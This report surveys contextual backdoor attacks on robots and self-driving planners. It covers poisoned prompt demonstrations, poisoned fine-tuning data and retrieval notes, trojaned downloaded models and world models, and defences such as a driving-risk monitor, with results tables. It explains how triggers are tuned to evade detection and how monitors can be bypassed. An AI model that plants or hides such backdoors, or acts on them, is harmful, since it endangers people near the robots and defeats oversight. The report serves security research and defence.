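# Contextual backdoors in robots and embodied AI agents, and world models and adversarial fine-tuning as defences

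## How embodied agents are built and where a backdoor can enter

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated environment, such as a robot arm, a walking robot or a self-driving car. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the system and that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In a contextual backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary part of the agent's situation, such as a word in an instruction or an object by the road. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) told a real vehicle to go straight slowly and stop behind a box. It stopped every time without the trigger, but hit the box in eight out of ten trials when the researchers placed a "helmet dog" the size of an A4 sheet within view of its camera.

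The defect was in a program that a language model had written for the car, and the brakes and camera worked correctly. Other agents have no such program, so a backdoor in them must be somewhere else. Where it can be depends on how each agent in these experiments turns an instruction into a movement.

### From an instruction to a movement

In the design that Liu and colleagues attacked, a large language model writes code for the robot. When the user types "microwave the bread", the model generates a short program: walk to the kitchen, find the microwave, put the bread in, switch it on. An interpreter runs the program line by line, and each line calls a module for walking, grasping or recognising objects. The model learns the program format from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning.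 The language model is not involved once the program is running, so a faulty branch in the code can stay inactive until the robot encounters the object that triggers it.

In another design, the language model makes decisions while the system is running. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studied driving systems in which the model reads a text description of the traffic, reasons in steps and picks an action such as a lane change. General-purpose models do this rather badly. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 68.8% of cases from a highway simulator and in 48% of cases from nuScenes, a collection of real street scenes. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples from the job at hand, raised these figures to 100% and 72%. Gains of that size explain why developers fine-tune. Some planners of this type also take in images.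 The planner in *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), built for a simulated four-legged robot, receives a map, a set of candidate waypoints, a memory of objects seen so far and pressure readings from the feet. It returns a target point, and conventional software plans the path and moves the legs.

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies do away with the intermediate text. A VLA policy turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. For a typical arm, *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack on such policies, describes one action by seven numbers:

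$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\alpha,\ \Delta\beta,\ \Delta\gamma,\ G)$$

The first three numbers in the action move the hand along the three axes, the next three rotate it, and $G$ controls the gripper. For example, if lengths are in metres, angles are in radians and 0 means a closed gripper, the action [0.02, 0, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.1, 0] moves the hand two centimetres along the first axis and one centimetre down, turns it by about six degrees and keeps the gripper closed.

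The open model *OpenVLA* (2024), which learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, divides the range of each of an action's seven numbers into 256 bins and predicts the seven bins one after another, much as a language model predicts words. It predicts about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. Other policies, such as π0, produce continuous motion. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes π0 as starting from random noise and following a learned field of directions until the noise becomes a smooth stretch of movement. With either kind of policy, a task can take hundreds of steps, and each action changes what the camera sees next, so a small early bias can grow into a missed grasp. VLA policies are also the hardest of these agents to audit, because they produce no program or written reasoning for a person to read.

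### What makes it a backdoor

The idea predates these robots. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US street signs that took a stop sign for a speed limit when a special sticker was on it. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, give the attacker's two aims in compact form. Let $f$ be the clean model, $f^*$ the backdoored one, $x$ an ordinary input, $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, and $y^*$ the output that the attacker wants. Then

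$$f^*(x) \approx f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(T(x)) = y^*.$$

The first condition hides the attack, because anyone who tests $f^*$ on ordinary inputs sees roughly what $f$ would have done. The second causes the harm by making $f^*$ output $y^*$, which in a robot might be a single action, such as opening the gripper, or an entire plan. Some attacks have no particular $y^*$. In *BadVLA*, for example, the triggered robot only has to fail at its task in some way.

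Jiao and colleagues also require that a clean model respond to an input with the trigger much as it would without it, so that $f(T(x)) \approx f(x)$. This requirement helps distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples and jailbreaks. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, in a way that causes errors in a model nobody has tampered with. A jailbreak is a prompt whose wording bypasses a model's safety training at the time of use. A backdoor requires earlier access to the system, after which a harmless input can trigger it.

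The attacker usually uses that earlier access for poisoning, which means altering training data, demonstrations or stored knowledge so that the model learns or follows the hidden behaviour. An attacker who runs the whole training process can also change the training objective, as in *BadVLA*.

"Contextual backdoor" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and the literature does not distinguish them clearly. Liu and colleagues use "context" to mean the prompt. Their attacker poisons a few of the worked examples in it, and the model reproduces the bad pattern in the code it writes. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts attacks through such examples in a separate class because the model generalises a flawed pattern from the prompt.

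In the broad sense, the context is the agent's surroundings or its own state, and the poison can be anywhere. The triggers in *FlowHijack* include an open drawer, an inverted cup, a potted plant in the background and a person wearing a watch. Zhang and colleagues use the pattern of pressure on a robot's feet as it crosses a patch of small stones, which can be detected without a camera. This report uses the broad sense from here on, except when discussing the attack of Liu and colleagues, whose car fits both senses.

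Ordinary triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. According to *BEAT*, an attack that uses household objects as triggers, an object is hard to implant reliably because its appearance changes with angle and lighting. Foot pressure is noisier still, since a bump against a wall or an unsteady step can resemble the stones. If this activates the backdoor at the wrong moment, the attack may be discovered.

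### The ways in

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks and 61 defences, distinguishes where an attacker gets in from what later activates the attack. A backdoor trained into a model's weights enters through the supply chain, even if a mug on a table triggers it. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who checks every camera image for strange objects would let an ordinary mug through and would still not have inspected the model.

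Planting a backdoor through the demonstrations in a prompt requires the least access. The attacker does not need the model's weights, so even a model behind a commercial API is vulnerable, although Liu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can supply one of the functions that the robot's program calls.

A backdoor can also enter through fine-tuning data. Developers collect this data from many places, including logs of earlier robot runs, and an attacker who can add examples to it can pair a trigger with the wrong behaviour. In a presentation on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Apostol Vassilev said that roughly 0.001% of the training data is enough to induce failures in generative models. That figure is not specific to robots, and the attacks on embodied agents generally use a far larger share.

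A backdoor can also enter, more subtly, through a knowledge database. Many language-model agents look up relevant notes before they decide, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Jiao and colleagues showed that a poisoned note can be accurate in every detail. It describes a rare scene, so that the system retrieves it when that scene occurs, and it contains a trigger word. Because the word has no effect on a clean model, the attacker must also tamper with the fine-tuning, though the note and the tampering each look harmless on their own.

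A backdoor can also enter through a pretrained model that users download. Training OpenVLA took 64 data-centre graphics processors fourteen days, but adapting it to a new robot is possible on a consumer card, so most laboratories will start from somebody else's weights. The attacker in *FlowHijack* fine-tunes an open model to contain a backdoor and publishes it as a high-performance variant. That description can be accurate, because the model performs well on clean inputs. *BadVLA* considers the related case of a customer who pays an outside company to do the training. Further training by the user does not always remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign detector for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

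The newest entry point is a downloaded world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next, given past observations and an action:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = W(o_1, \ldots, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and the hat marks a prediction. Given the latest camera images and the command "move left two centimetres", a world model predicts what the camera will show after the move. Many world models predict a compressed description instead of an image. In the version that Riaño and colleagues attack, an encoder $e$ turns the observation into a short list of numbers, $z_t = e(o_t)$, and a second network $g$ predicts the next list, $z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t)$.

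A controller can practise inside such predictions without moving a real robot, or use them to rank candidate plans before choosing one. Developers can also use a world model as a safety device, for example by comparing its predictions with what the robot then sees. All these uses require them to trust the world model. Riaño and colleagues consider an attacker who tampers only with the world model, while the user trains a controller on clean data and never encounters the trigger. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding danger in safety checks a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified as safe.

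Researchers have studied these routes very unevenly. Liu, Guo and colleagues surveyed 58 attacks, of which 29 involve cameras and other sensors and only two involve demonstrations, memory or retrieved documents. They caution that the number of papers measures research attention rather than danger.

### How experiments keep score

Three measures recur in these experiments, and an invented example illustrates them. A robot arm puts cups on a shelf, but an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes it drop the cup whenever a red mug is on the table.

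Testers first run the arm 100 times without the mug, and it shelves the cup in 94 of these rollouts (complete attempts at a task). An untampered arm shelves it in 95, with or without the mug. Clean performance is how well the agent does its normal task when no trigger is present. Here it has fallen by one point, which nobody would notice. Attackers aim for this, so a good score on a standard benchmark is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

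Next come 100 rollouts with the red mug in view. The arm drops the cup in 80, fails in some other way in 10 and succeeds in 10. The attack success rate is the share of triggered runs that count as successful attacks, and everything hangs on "count". If only a dropped cup qualifies, the rate is 80%. If any failure does, it is 90%. *BadVLA* uses a third definition, which compares the backdoored model's task success (SR) with that of a clean baseline and also penalises any loss of clean performance:

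$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1, \left(1 - \frac{\text{SR}_{\text{trigger}}}{\text{SR}^{\text{base}}_{\text{trigger}}}\right) \cdot \frac{\text{SR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{SR}^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

For the invented arm this gives (1 − 10/95) × (94/95), or 88.5%. The robot and the runs are the same under each definition, so attack success rates from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines them.

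Finally, the testers replace the red mug with an orange one, and the arm drops the cup in 5 of 50 rollouts. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless situations that set off the attack, is therefore 10%. Jiao and colleagues measure this rate on similar near-miss scenes, which is a demanding test. Liu and colleagues report a related rate, the share of cases in which the model writes defective code although the instruction doesn't contain the trigger word. For a detector, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. At a rate of 3%, an arm that does 1,000 harmless runs a day will set off 30 false alarms a day.

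*StepTrigger* reports results for all three measures. The backdoored planner behaved normally on 98.75% of clean samples and chose to head for the stand-in for a person on 76.25% of samples with the true trigger. It ignored 92.5% of misleading pressure events, a false alarm rate of 7.5%. These rates describe the planner's choices on a stored test set, so they do not show how often a walking robot would have reached its target. Liu, Guo and colleagues raise the same problem about jailbreaks, many of which succeed on paper but fail in the world because the robot lacks the skill, cannot reach the object, or has a collision limit that stops it first.

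## Poisoned demonstrations that make a language model write unsafe robot code

The program that drove the car into the box contained no visible mistake, and GPT-3.5-turbo had written it in answer to an ordinary instruction. Liu and colleagues had tampered with the worked examples in the model's prompt, which researchers call demonstrations, and with one of the functions that the program called. Neither change causes a crash on its own. The harm occurs when the demonstrations influence the program that the model writes and that program then controls the car.

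### From the demonstrations to the robot

For the Jetbot, a small open-source robot car, Liu and colleagues wrote about 50 demonstrations, each of which pairs an instruction in plain English with a correct program, and put 12 of them in the prompt. In symbols, a model $F$ receives demonstrations $D$ and a user's instruction $x$ and writes a program $y$. The agent $A$ then runs the program in its surroundings $E$, which results in some behaviour $d$:

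$$y = F(D, x), \qquad d = A(y, E)$$

The attacker changes some of the pairs in $D$ so that the instruction contains a trigger word and the program calls a function that the attacker has supplied. The function has a harmless name that suits the instruction. For example, where the instruction asks the car to drive slowly, the program calls a function that appears to reduce the car's speed. From a few such pairs, the model learns to call this function when an instruction contains "slowly". It learns to leave the call out otherwise from the clean pairs in the same prompt, whose programs don't use the function. When a user later gives a new instruction containing the word, the model writes a new program that includes the call.

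Liu and colleagues poisoned about half of the demonstrations in each prompt, which they describe as just a few. In the main experiments this was about four of eight, and in the vehicle tests it was six of twelve. When they raised the share from one in eight to all eight, the attack succeeded more often. The model also wrote more defective programs for innocent instructions, because fewer clean demonstrations remained to show when to leave the function out.

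The attack's success depends heavily on how the demonstrations are worded. On a task that involves comparing photographs, eight randomly chosen demonstrations with the backdoor added produced a successful attack in only 20.6% of cases. Success rose to 90.5% after Liu and colleagues had other language models repeatedly criticise and reword the demonstrations. They also adapted a simpler published attack, which inserts a trigger phrase at a random place. It succeeded in 67.2% of cases on the same task, but the model also wrote the defect into 56% of programs for instructions without the trigger. An attack that misfires that often would be easy to notice, so the rewording makes the attack more selective as well as more successful.

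### Why the attack uses two triggers

The trigger word has to be common, because the attacker will not be there to type it. Liu and colleagues therefore chose words that users of each system would use anyway: "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully" for driving, "put", "give" and "set" for housework, and the names of colours for tasks with images. The attack also worked with similar words that were not in the poisoned demonstrations. On the Jetbot, it succeeded in 85% of runs with "slower" and 75% with "tardily". Misspellings of "slowly" had an average success rate of 83%.

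If a common word were the only trigger, testing would quickly expose the backdoor, because the car would crash whenever someone told it to drive slowly. The attack therefore has a second condition, an object in view, which the attacker can control. The faulty function slows the car while checking the camera image for the object. It then brings the car to a stop as the user asked, unless the object is there, in which case it issues a different command.

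So the word determines whether the faulty function is in the program at all, and the object determines whether the function misbehaves. For a run in which both are present, the chance of harm is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{call, object in view}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call, recognised})$$

The language model affects only the first term. The second depends on the robot's vision software, and the third on whether anything stops the robot once the function has misbehaved. A low success rate can therefore reflect a resistant model, a poor camera angle or a good emergency brake.

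This arrangement also makes a false activation, in which the model writes a defective program for an instruction without the trigger word, less serious, because the program works correctly until the object appears. If the false activation rate is 7.5% and the object is in view in one run out of a hundred, roughly one run in 1,300 without the word would go wrong.

The function looks for a category of object, so the attacker doesn't need one specially prepared item. In the photograph task, a backdoor triggered by kites succeeded in 86.9% of cases across five different pictures of kites. Removing one suspicious object from a room therefore doesn't remove the trigger.

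### Results on simulated robots and images

Liu and colleagues built five kinds of harm into their functions: dangerous or unwanted actions, slowing the agent until it is useless, shutting it down, producing biased content and stealing private images. Their main experiments tested the first kind, using GPT-3.5-turbo with three systems that turn a model's code into action. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the unwanted behaviour when both triggers were present.

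ProgPrompt plans household chores for a simulated person-like agent. Here the trigger was a blue mobile phone on a coffee table. When told to fetch a banana, the compromised agent picked up the phone and threw it in the bin. The faulty code was in the function for entering a room, which almost any chore might need.

VoxPoser controls a simulated robot arm. Its programs produce three-dimensional maps that mark where the hand should go and what it should avoid, and a motion planner follows the maps. The attack corrupted the map-making function, so the arm reached for the wrong object. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user asks the arm to put rubbish in a can, and it puts a tomato there instead.

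Visual Programming is software rather than a robot, and it writes short programs that answer questions about pictures or edit them. A successful attack made the program answer "dog", or place a label or an edit on the dog in the picture.

| Test | Attack success | False activation | Clean performance, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgPrompt, household tasks | 82.5% | 7.5% | 18% → 16% |
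| VoxPoser, arm movements | 83.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% → 63.3% |
| Visual Programming, comparing image pairs | 90.5% | 9.5% | 62.4% → 61.9% |
| Visual Programming, questions about images | 86.6% | 7.1% | 50.5% → 48.8% |
| Visual Programming, image editing | 87.0% | 10.9% | 66.4% → 63.0% |
| Visual Programming, tagging objects | 92.5% | 9.4% | 77.6% → 76.8% |

The four highest success rates all come from the system without a body. On the two simulated robots, the attack had success rates a little above 80% and clearly beat the alternatives. On ProgPrompt, the best alternative reached 70%, with a false activation rate of 25%.

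Clean performance never fell by more than 3.4 percentage points, but some of these agents performed poorly even before the attack. ProgPrompt completed fewer than one in five household tasks, and a two-point fall would be hard to notice in an agent that fails most of the time. A more reliable agent would give a defender a steadier baseline, but the falls in the table could still be mistaken for noise in a short test.

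### The vehicle tests

The Jetbot experiments took place in an indoor model road system and covered three scenarios: keeping to a lane, following another car without hitting it, and parking. Each instruction contained a trigger word. Each scenario had 20 runs with the trigger object beside the road and 20 without it. With the object in view, the attack succeeded in all 20 lane-keeping runs, 18 of the following runs and 19 of the parking runs.

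These rates of 90% to 100% somewhat overstate the backdoor's effect, because the little car was unreliable anyway. In three sets of 20 runs without the object, it left its lane four times, hit the car in front five times and failed to park five times. The backdoor probably didn't cause those failures, because the car's clean performance was 76.7% when the instruction contained no trigger word, which also means it failed about 23% of the time. Across the Jetbot tests, failures rose from 14 in 60 runs without the object to 57 in 60 with it.

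The test on a full-size vehicle gives clearer evidence from fewer runs. Liu and colleagues used a pre-release commercial self-driving vehicle, whose maker they could not name, on a closed test road with cardboard boxes as obstacles. GPT-3.5-turbo translated the driver's instructions into commands for the chassis. The vehicle collided in eight of ten triggered runs and in none of the ten others, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ten runs are too few to estimate the triggered collision rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 44% to 97%.

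The recordings from the vehicle show why two attacks failed. Its vision software recognised the object in the eight runs that ended in a collision. In the other two, distance and viewing angle prevented recognition, and the vehicle stopped as instructed. Recognition, the second term in the product, therefore limited the attack, and a better camera would have made it more reliable. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle began to warn and brake, but only in the last half second. Liu and colleagues compare this with an average driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds, so a person behind the wheel could not have reacted in time.

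They tested the other four harms more briefly. On the Jetbot, a backdoor that cut power to the motors worked in 82% of 60 trials, and one that photographed bystanders' faces and sent the pictures to the attacker worked in 90%. In the image-editing system, a needless picture-generation step raised the average processing time from about 3 seconds to 12. A biased selection function, which recognised only white people as "important people", succeeded in eight of ten cases, too small a sample to show much more than that the attack is possible.

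### Defences at each stage

A defender can intervene in the prompt, the program, or the robot's behaviour, and Liu and colleagues tried at least one defence at each of these three stages.

The first prompt defence was ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence less natural. It relies on the attacker's trigger usually being an odd word, so that the sentence reads more smoothly without it. ONION identified the trigger in only two of 20 poisoned prompts. This is unsurprising because "red" and "yellow" are natural words in a description of a picture, and adjusting the filter's sensitivity is unlikely to help much with such triggers.

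The researchers next tested whether clean demonstrations could dilute the poisoned ones. A user who cannot see the attacker's demonstrations can still add trustworthy ones before making a request. Adding up to eight reduced attack success from 95.2% to 80.6%. The researchers suspect that more would have lowered it further, but the model's limit on prompt length prevented them from trying. Current models accept far longer prompts, so a defender today could add hundreds of clean demonstrations. It is an open question whether that would outweigh the poisoned ones, but it would be fairly cheap to test.

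A retriever, a tool that picks the demonstrations most relevant to the user's request, improved clean performance slightly. But 42% of the demonstrations it picked were poisoned, and the attack still succeeded in 87.6% of cases. Relevance is a poor filter for poisoned demonstrations because a poisoned demonstration about a yellow object is still relevant to a question about a yellow object.

At the program stage, an automatic scanner for backdoors in Python code detected 5% of 20 defective programs. Liu and colleagues then asked five developers, each with three to five years of experience, to inspect 20 programs alongside the instructions that had produced them. None of the developers found anything suspicious, because the defect was inside a function whose contents were hidden from them. When the researchers showed them all the code, they found the defect in 65% of the programs, with an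 average checking time of 15.4 minutes.

The last defence was a driving-risk monitor for the Jetbot, which ignored the text and the code. It was based on a method that Ryan, Murphy and Mullins published in 2020, which treats abnormal driving as a symptom of a technical fault. The monitor combined an image-processing neural network with a statistical model of driving behaviour to calculate a risk score. If the score exceeded 50, the car stopped at once and dropped its remaining commands. Over 20 test cases, attack success fell from 95% to 25%, and clean performance fell by about 10%.

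The monitor did best because it checked how the car drove, and an attack meant to cause a crash must at some point make the car drive dangerously. Inspecting the poisoned demonstrations or the program reveals little, since the demonstrations read naturally and the program is logical. The monitor can detect dangerous driving without being given the trigger word or object, whether the cause is a backdoor, a bug or a dirty lens. Some of the remaining 25% may not be caused by the attack, since the Jetbot failed nearly as often with no trigger in view.

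The same reasoning explains why the monitor is specific to one harm. Dangerous driving raises the risk score, but the score does not rise if the car photographs passers-by while driving safely, or if it is stationary because an attacker has switched off its motors. In the, second case, the monitor can only stop the car and abandon all commands, which is roughly what the attacker wanted. Each other harm would need its own monitor, such as one for network traffic or computing load. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker might compromise the monitor too. The monitor may also work less well at higher speeds. The Jetbot travelled at 1 km/h in the lane-keeping and following scenarios, which left plenty of time to stop, whereas the full-size vehicle braked too late to prevent its collisions.

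In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) later planted a backdoor by fine-tuning four small open language models that send commands to a wheeled robot. The attack succeeded in about 83% of triggered cases, meaning that the robot turned left although the user had asked for something else. They then had a second language model compare each command with the user's request before the robot executed it. This check reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% and barely changed performance without the trigger, but it increased the delay between request and movement from under one second to eight or nine seconds.

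That check works because a left turn plainly contradicts a request to go forward. If it were applied to the generated program, it would probably miss the attack of Liu and colleagues, just as the developers did, because a call to a slowing-down function is a sensible response to "slowly". The check would have to examine the commands the function produces while the robot is moving. An eight-second delay is too long for a car, but perhaps not for a household robot about to throw away a phone.

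### What the attacker has to control

In the experiments above, the attack needs more access than its reputation suggests. The attacker has to place demonstrations in a prompt that users cannot see, get a faulty function into the robot's software, and put an object where the robot will pass. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, understates these requirements when it calls attacks through demonstrations "particularly stealthy and feasible" in real deployments and lists them separately from attacks on the supply chain.

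The hardest part of the attack is getting the harmful function onto the robot. Liu and colleagues assume that it arrives in a routine update with a plausible description, and that users never read its code. But an attacker who can install code this way has already broken into the robot by conventional means, and could corrupt the braking function, which every program calls, without touching the language model. The poisoned demonstrations make the backdoor harder to find, because they make the model call a function its programs would otherwise have no reason to use, and only for certain instructions, so most programs contain no trace of it. Most of the capacity for harm is still in the function itself.

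The shutdown attack is a partial exception, because the harmful command was already part of the Jetbot's interface. A model that learned to write that command into a program could stop the car without any outside code. But a reviewer could see the command in the program unless the attacker hid it inside another function.

It is easier to imagine how an attacker could get the demonstrations into the prompt, at least when users reach the model through somebody else's service. Many companies sell access to a general model with their own hidden instructions added to the prompt. Liu and colleagues also describe a route in which the attacker downloads a model, infects it and publishes the copy. That route makes less sense for this kind of poisoning because the demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so the copy would be harmless unless the attacker also persuaded people to use the accompanying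 prompt.

The most realistic attacker is therefore a dishonest supplier who provides access to the model, a ready-made prompt and a library of robot functions. Some customers do rely on one supplier for all three, and they have reason to worry. Their most useful defence is to install only functions whose code a trusted person has read. This breaks the main version of the attack, whatever the model has learned from its demonstrations. However, the developers' 65% detection rate suggests that one reading would catch many of the harmful functions but still miss a good few.

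### Whether it would work on newer models

The three language models in the study, GPT-3.5-turbo, Davinci-002 and the first Gemini, all date from 2023 or earlier. The surveys of the field list no replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues, which covers work up to 15 August 2026, includes only one other attack through an agent's context, and it involves multimodal agents that receive untrusted material through several channels. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists three backdoors in robot planners, and only the one by Liu, Zhou and colleagues uses poisoned demonstrations.

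A replication could find the attack either more or less effective. One reason to expect it to be more effective is that the attack exploits a model's ability to infer a rule from examples, and newer models are better at this. There was a hint of this effect in the original study, where Gemini had the highest attack success rate, at 94.3%, and a false activation rate of 19%. Liu and colleagues suspect that it learned from the demonstrations too readily. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more prone to reproduce a malicious pattern from their prompt.

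However, Hu and colleagues also report that such attacks transfer badly from one model to another, and that a few poisoned examples are weaker than fine-tuning because they have to override what the model learned in training. A newer model might also respond with a remark about an unexplained function that appears in half of its examples, or with a request to see what the function does. Nobody has measured how often that happens with robot code.

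Evidence from ordinary programming suggests that the weakness persists. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that an older attack using poisoned demonstrations made four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write vulnerable code in an average of 62.5% of cases on one task and 36.2% on another.

The nearest robot experiment is in *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), where a language model steers a simulated four-legged robot out of a room, one command at a time. In the paper's scenario, the supplier of the controller hides an extra rule in the model's standing instructions. A rare sequence of three movements in the robot's recent history triggers the rule. The attack counted as successful if the robot was still in the room after four minutes. With Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, it succeeded in all ten runs of every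 combination of robot and room. With Qwen2-72B, it failed in only one run, because the robot started so close to a door that it left before the researchers could activate the trigger. Without the trigger, the robots usually got out in eight to ten runs out of ten.

These success rates are higher than those of Liu and colleagues, and the attack needs no faulty function, because the model itself issues the harmful command, an emergency stop. But the test was easier, because the hidden instructions stated the rule. It measured whether a model obeys a rule rather than whether it infers one from examples. The researchers also inserted the three movements into the robot's recorded history by hand after its first twenty steps, so the test did not measure how often a robot would make them in that order by itself.

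## Ordinary scenes as triggers in language-model planners

Poisoned demonstrations and hidden instructions are text, so a suspicious user could in principle find and read them. Jiao and colleagues put the backdoor in the planner's weights, where a user can't read it. Using training data that included poisoned examples, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to plan for cars, and GPT-3.5 to plan for a household robot. In their scenario, the attacker then publishes the planner and advertises that it outperforms general-purpose models. The attacks, called BALD, differ in their triggers and in what the attacker has to do once the agent is running.

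In the highway test, the planner reads the time to collision in each lane and should choose the lane with more time, but the attack makes it choose the one with less. In the street scenes from nuScenes, the planner can speed up, slow down, change lane or carry on, and the attack makes it speed up. In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the planner writes a program for the robot, and the attack makes the robot put a knife on a bed. For the cars, the attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the planner picks the attacker's action. For the robot, a run counts as a success if the knife ends up on the bed, whatever else the robot does.

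### What the attacker must do while the agent runs

The simplest attack uses a rare phrase, "in arcane parlance", as its trigger. It succeeded in every triggered driving case on all three models. Poisoning 7.5% of the training data was enough to nearly match that result on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. But no road user will supply the phrase, so the attacker has to break into the running system and insert it into the description that the planner receives. An attacker with that access could falsify the description instead, for instance by swapping the two collision times. The main advantage of the backdoor over falsification is that the inserted words look meaningless rather than false.

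An attacker who hides the phrase in a retrieved note doesn't need to break in, but must be able to add a note to the planner's database and send queries to the retriever. For the highway, the note described a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on. This description was specific enough for the retriever to find the note reliably, and the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases. For the street scenes, the notes described a grey bin in the road, and success fell to 35.5%. The rate was the same for all three models because the retriever fetched a poisoned note in only 11 of 31 test scenes, and each time the planner made the attacker's choice. The attacker can also switch to a new scene later by adding another note, because the fine-tuning ties the bad decision to the phrase and not to the scene.

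In the scene attack, the trigger is a situation rather than a phrase in the input. The attacker therefore needs no access to the running system and only has to arrange the scene or wait for it to occur.

### A grey bin and a kitchen

In the driving version, the trigger is a grey rubbish bin in the road ahead. In one published training example, a car is doing 6 mph on a wet street with the bin in its path. The reasoning given is that, although a driver would normally stop or avoid the bin, accelerating will keep the traffic moving. In the matching example with a blue bin, the car slows down.

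The planner works from written descriptions, so Jiao and colleagues tested it by having a language model add a grey bin to descriptions of nuScenes streets. The success rates therefore assume that the car's vision software detects the bin and identifies its colour correctly. Recognition sometimes failed on Liu and colleagues' full-size vehicle. The rates measure the planner's choice of action, not whether a car hit anything.

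In the household version, the trigger is any task that takes the robot into the kitchen. In one example, the simulated robot puts a plate in the sink as asked, then picks up a knife and puts it on the bed. The knife reached the bed in 85% of triggered runs. A person watching in the kitchen might notice nothing wrong, since the robot finishes the chore first.

The kitchen is too common a scene to be a good trigger for a hidden backdoor. Six of the ten standard test tasks involve it, so the robot's owner would probably notice the backdoor within a day by finding a knife on the bed. Because of this overlap, Jiao and colleagues had to measure the robot's clean performance on 19 other tasks, with GPT-4's solutions as the standard. The 67% it scored there is not comparable with the 40% that a cleanly fine-tuned planner scored on the original ten.

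A backdoor triggered by a grey bin in the road can stay hidden longer than one with a more common trigger, provided that the planner can distinguish the bin from everything else a car might meet.

### Why near misses matter

A near miss is a scene that differs from the trigger in some detail, such as having a blue bin or a grey mailbox instead of a grey bin. Jiao and colleagues first poisoned GPT-3.5 without special precautions. The backdoor fired in 94% of test scenes with the grey bin and in 96% of near misses. The model had evidently learned to accelerate towards objects in the road, rather than grey bins specifically, and any road test would expose that fault.

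They then added three steps when preparing the training data. First, a language model rewrote the reasoning so that the bad decision sounded sensible, because openly malicious text can damage a model's safety training and make the tampering easier to notice. Second, they included scenes that nearly matched the trigger, paired with the correct decision. Third, they made the reasoning start differently for bad and correct decisions, by stating whether the scene met an invented rule about grey bins.

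| Steps used | Attack success | False alarm rate on near misses | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Rewritten reasoning | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Rewritten reasoning and near misses | 18% | 10% | 54% |
| All three | 78% | 12% | 64% |

Near misses removed most of the false alarms but nearly removed the attack too. The attack recovered only when the planner had to write down which case it was in before deciding. A plausible reason is that this turns a fine distinction, one colour word in a long description, into an explicit step that later reasoning can follow.

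Experiments outside robotics help explain why contrast matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists came from a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German, and every request for a list contained the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without the name, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for no others. They attribute this to the task and the trigger always occurring together in the poisoned data, so that nothing links the behaviour to the trigger rather than the task until clean examples of the same task are added.

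The parallel with BALD is imperfect, since near misses without the distinct reasoning weakened its attack. BALD's near misses were much closer to the trigger, and by default there were only 21 of them alongside 42 grey-bin scenes. Still, both results are a problem for anyone who checks training data one example at a time. An example in which a car slows down for a blue bin is correct and safe, so there would be no reason to filter it out.

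Even a false alarm rate of 12% may be too high for the attacker. If a car met 100 grey bins and 1,000 similar objects, it would accelerate at 78 of the bins and 120 of the similar objects, so most of its misbehaviour would happen where the attacker didn't want it.

*BEAT* suggests that attackers can do better by training on pairs of images that differ only in whether the trigger object is present. In one setting, where the trigger was a vase, this training cut false activations from 81% to zero and raised attack success from 69% to 81%. However, the harmless test scenes simply had no vase. Scenes with a similar object, such as a jug, would be a harder test because the planner might still react to it.

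### Results by model and dataset

With all three steps in place, the scene attack's results varied widely across the driving tests. The last column compares a cleanly fine-tuned planner with the backdoored one.

| Planner | Dataset | Attack success | False alarm rate on near misses | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Highway | 95.1% | 13.1% | 100% → 78.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | nuScenes | 78.0% | 12.0% | 72.0% → 64.0% |
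| LLaMA2 | Highway | 74.2% | 22.6% | 100% → 93.5% |
| LLaMA2 | nuScenes | 86.0% | 16.0% | 70.0% → 66.0% |
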